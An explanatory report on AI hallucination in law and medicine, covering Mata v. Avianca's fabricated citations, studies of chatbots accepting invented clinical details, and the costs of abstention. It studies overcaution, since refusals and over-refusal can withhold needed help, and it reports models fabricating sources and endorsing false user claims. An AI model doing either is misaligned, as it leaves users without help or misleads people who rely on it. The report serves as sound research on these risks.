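Some of the decline may come from late reporting. The quarterly figures add up to 1,390 cases, 944 of them from before 2026. The database held only 712 cases at the end of 2025, so if the quarterly figures go by the date of the decision, Charlotin found about a quarter of the 944 after that. The counts for the latest quarters will probably grow in the same way.

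*Mata v. Avianca*, decided in New York in June 2023, shows how a false citation can get past several chances to catch it. This is the case in which lawyers had to pay $5,000. Charlotin's entry describes the following sequence:

1. A client sued the airline Avianca over a personal injury, and the airline asked the court to dismiss the claim.
2. The client's lawyers had limited access to federal cases through their research subscription, so they used ChatGPT to find precedents.
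3. They filed a document that cited at least six decisions that did not exist, among them *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, complete with invented quotations.
4. Avianca's lawyers and the court questioned the cases. The client's lawyers stood by them and submitted what they presented as copies of the opinions. ChatGPT had written these too, and they contained more false citations.
5. Judge P. Kevin Castel found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith. He fined the two lawyers and their firm and ordered them to write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion.

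The judge punished the lawyers mainly for the fourth step, in which they took more text from the program that had invented *Varghese* when they could have looked the case up in a court database. A second answer from the same model is weak evidence because the model can repeat its mistake.

The entry lists ten fabricated cases, one false quotation and seven real cases that the lawyers misrepresented. Looking up each citation would have exposed the fabricated cases, but somebody would have had to read the real ones to see that they didn't support the argument. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, describes free tools for checking AI's work against court records, and notes that legal errors range from fake cases to arguments that quietly harm the client. Hicks also notes that most of the people in Charlotin's database were representing themselves. They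 may not have the training to spot a bad argument or a colleague to ask.

Nobody knows how many false citations courts fail to notice. Sobel, Liu and Park looked for invalid case citations in millions of filings from 2015 to 2025 and found no spike, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Sobel, Liu & Park on Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026). One explanation they give is that people also make mistakes when they cite cases. A mistyped page number and an invented case can both produce an invalid citation, so a program that only checks validity can't easily tell them apart. The absence of a spike makes it less likely that hallucinated citations have overwhelmed the courts, but it doesn't show that they are rare.

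### Invented details in clinical questions

In medicine, a question given to a model may already contain a false statement. A doctor might copy an old error into a patient's notes or mishear the name of a condition. Mahmud Omar and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai tested how chatbots respond to such errors, as reported in Medical Economics' *AI chatbots lack skepticism, repeat and expand on user-fed medical misinformation* (2025). Physicians wrote 300 short patient cases, each with one invented disease, symptom, sign or test result, and the researchers asked six models to interpret them.

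A response counted as a hallucination if it endorsed the invented detail, elaborated on it or treated it as valid. It passed if it expressed doubt, flagged a possible error or didn't mention the detail. In a second round, the researchers added a one-line warning to the prompt that the information might be inaccurate. The warning didn't identify the false detail, according to Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*.

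Without the warning, error rates ranged from 50% to 82.7%. A distilled version of DeepSeek did worst, and GPT-4o did best overall. Lowering the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words less random, had no real effect. Omar, Agbareia and colleagues then repeated the test on GPT-5 in *New Model, Old Risks?* (2025).

| Model | Accepted the invented detail | With a warning in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
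| Average of the six models | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 23% |
| GPT-5 | 65% | 7.67% |

GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o without a warning but much better with one. It could apparently recognise most of the invented details but didn't question the user's text by default. A one-line warning could therefore help a hospital a lot. But even with the warning, GPT-5 had a 7.67% error rate. If it read 20 notes that each contained an invented detail, it would have an 80% chance of accepting at least one, assuming independent errors.

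A model can pass the test by leaving out the invented detail, which would leave the doctor unaware that the record was wrong. Every case also contained a false detail, so the results don't show how often the warning makes a model flag true details as doubtful. If the warning led a model to question real but rare diseases, the harm would be much like that of over-refusal.

Confining a model to supplied documents could make this problem worse. In this test the supplied document is the patient's record, so an instruction to answer only from it would make the model more likely to accept the invented disease.

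A larger study followed in February 2026. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* reports that researchers sent more than a million prompts to nine models and found that the models could repeat false medical claims from realistic hospital notes and social media discussions. According to HLTH (2026), Eyal Klang, one of the researchers, said that models tend to treat confident clinical language as true. This is a problem in hospitals, where errors in the records are usually written in that language.

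These results don't show how the strongest models of late 2026 would behave. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and comparing it with GPT-4o shows that a newer model can do worse on this test while doing better on others.

### Real sources that do not support the answer

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests models in conversations of several turns, each starting from one of 950 questions about legal cases, medical guidelines, research or coding. These conversations are harder than single questions because the model has more text to keep track of and may build on its own earlier mistakes. For example, if it gives the wrong year for a guideline in its first reply, it may go on to explain recommendations that the guideline never contained.

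The model has to cite a source for each factual claim. A judging program then searches the web, opens the cited source, even if it is a PDF, and checks whether the text supports the claim. This catches unsupported claims attributed to real sources, which a search for the title alone would miss. For example, a model might cite a real high blood pressure guideline for a target value that appears nowhere in it.

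The best system tested, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, still hallucinated about 30% of the time. Fan and colleagues found that errors of content, where the source doesn't support the claim, remained common even with search. Anthropic has since released several stronger models, so 30% is not a good estimate of how often the best systems hallucinate now. The questions were also chosen to be hard. The kind of error is more informative than the rate because Magesh and colleagues counted the same kind in legal research tools.

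### What an abstention costs

A model that abstains on every doubtful question will make fewer mistakes, but the person asking still needs an answer. A lawyer with a filing due tonight may miss the deadline while looking for a precedent. A patient who asks whether to stop a medicine before an operation may do nothing, or may ask a friend who knows less than the model. Most tests of hallucination give an abstention zero points and don't count the harm that can follow.

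These methods can fall short when people ask how soon to seek medical care. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes a test in which a widely used consumer health tool failed to direct users appropriately to emergency care in a significant number of serious cases. Answering "I don't know" in such a case would avoid a false statement, but it could cause the same delay as bad advice unless the tool also told the person to call a doctor.

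People also dislike abstentions. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 people rated a chatbot's replies over 18 exchanges. The TruthfulQA questions covered subjects such as health, law and finance, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had written a correct answer and a deliberately false one to each. Depending on the group, the chatbot never refused, occasionally refused or often refused, and it gave some groups a reason for refusing, such as a lack of relevant information.

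- Participants were most satisfied with correct answers, then with false ones, and least satisfied with refusals. They preferred false answers to refusals even though they rated them as less accurate than the correct ones.
- An explanation made refusals more acceptable when they were rare but not when they were frequent. Even with explanations, occasional refusals left average satisfaction slightly lower than no refusals at all.
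- Participants with a strong need for definite answers took a dimmer view of systems that refused. They were also worse at telling correct answers from false ones.
- A chatbot that sometimes refused earned no extra trust for the answers it did give.

The last result gives reason to doubt that users will learn to value a cautious model. Participants didn't put more trust in the answers of a system that admits when it doesn't know, though it would have been reasonable to do so.

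Developers often use people's ratings as a reward in training, and ratings like these would favour a false answer over an honest refusal. A developer could therefore penalise wrong answers in one part of training and undo some of the effect in another.

The participants, though, had no personal stake in the answers and never had to act on them. A patient who had taken a wrong dose might feel differently about refusals. Users can also be satisfied with answers that don't benefit them. Nahar and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which an AI persona made up answers to 52% of unanswerable questions, and users accepted more than half of those answers.

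### Why one penalty cannot fit every question

A reward that subtracts λ points for a wrong answer sets a single confidence threshold, λ/(1 + λ), for every question in training. The right threshold depends on the question. Let b be the benefit of a right answer, h the harm of a wrong one and d the harm of getting no answer. If the model has probability q of being right, answering is better than abstaining when

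qb − (1 − q)h > −d

which gives

q > (h − d) / (b + h)

The table applies this to three questions, with values made up for illustration.

| Question | b | h | d | Answer if more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which company makes this drug? | 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% sure |
| What dose should a child get? | 1 | 49 | 0 | 98% sure |
| The same dose in an emergency with no doctor in reach | 1 | 49 | 30 | 38% sure |

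With λ = 1, a model that is 60% sure of the child's dose would answer and lose 19 points on average. With λ = 49, it would withhold that answer, but it would also refuse to name the manufacturer when it was 95% sure. In the emergency, it would wait for 98% confidence even though the delay would do more harm than a guess. Any value in between is wrong for at least two of the three questions.

A threshold that depends on the question would solve this in principle, and He and colleagues' training method allows one to be set in the prompt. But someone still has to know the stakes in advance, and the question's wording often doesn't reveal them. For example, "How much paracetamol can I take?" is a routine question from a healthy adult, but it is dangerous if the person asking has liver disease and doesn't mention it.

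Wrong answers to the same question also differ in how much harm they can do. If the correct dose is 5 mg, an answer of 5.5 mg may do no harm and an answer of 50 mg may kill. A reward that only marks answers right or wrong penalizes both errors equally. Penalizing the larger error more would require a grader to rate the harm of each wrong answer, which takes more medical knowledge than comparing the answer with a reference.

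Some researchers have begun to classify errors by the harm they could cause. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, propose a scheme for summaries of medical consultations. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, asked five models 100 questions about orthodontics, 45 of which named something that doesn't exist. They sorted the errors into clinical, operational and epistemic tiers, because acting on an invented treatment protocol has different consequences from reading an invented citation. None of the training methods covered so far uses such a scale.

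### What human checking adds and misses

The usual answer to all these problems is to have a professional check the output, which can help a great deal. If 2% of citations are false and a reviewer catches 90% of them, the chance that a brief with 20 citations still contains a false one falls from 33% to about 4%. Courts have started to demand such checks. UNC Law Library describes a change to one state's court rules that requires verification that the authorities cited in filings "exist and are accurately cited".

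The calculation assumes that the reviewer stays equally alert, which is doubtful when errors become rare. Suppose a better model makes false citations only 0.5% of the time, but the less alert reviewer catches only half of them. The share of briefs with a false citation would rise from about 4% to 5%, even though the model makes false citations a quarter as often.

People also skip the check for practical reasons. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) points out that checking can use up the hours that the tool saved. It cites a March 2026 study in which service workers' main reason for not validating AI-generated content was that nobody was paying attention to the errors. Even a scolding from a judge may not get people to check. Masnick's *ai hallucinations* reports a June 2026 case in which lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a campaign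 group, were caught citing fake cases and then filed a corrected brief with more of them.

Training people to use AI doesn't fully protect them from its errors either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI and knew that such tools make mistakes. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. The researchers had planted clinically significant errors in ChatGPT's suggestions for one group. This group's diagnostic reasoning scores were significantly lower than those of the group that received correct suggestions.

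Experts may also disagree about what counts as an error, which makes hallucination rates based on their labels uncertain. In *Benchmarking GPT-5 in radiation oncology*, four specialists rated GPT-5's treatment recommendations, and only one reported any hallucinations. One disputed suggestion was zoledronic acid, a drug that strengthens bones, every six months for three years. Three specialists called it incorrect and the fourth called it a hallucination. The paper describes it as an osteoporosis regimen that oncologists don't recognise. But ABCSG-12, a large Austrian trial in early breast cancer, used this schedule, so the suggestion may have been reasonable for some patients and wrong for others.

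*Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* describes a system at hospitals in Taiwan that drafted notes for nurses to pass on at the end of a shift. In early tests, it sometimes produced an average body temperature that nobody had recorded. The developers added an input restriction to the prompt, forbidding new values and inferences, and required a nurse to review, correct and confirm every note. They judged the remaining risk unacceptable for vital signs.

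They therefore stopped using the model for that part of the note, and the system now copies temperature and other vital signs directly from the patient's record. The model still summarises radiology and examination reports, where it picks out important text and has seemed more reliable.
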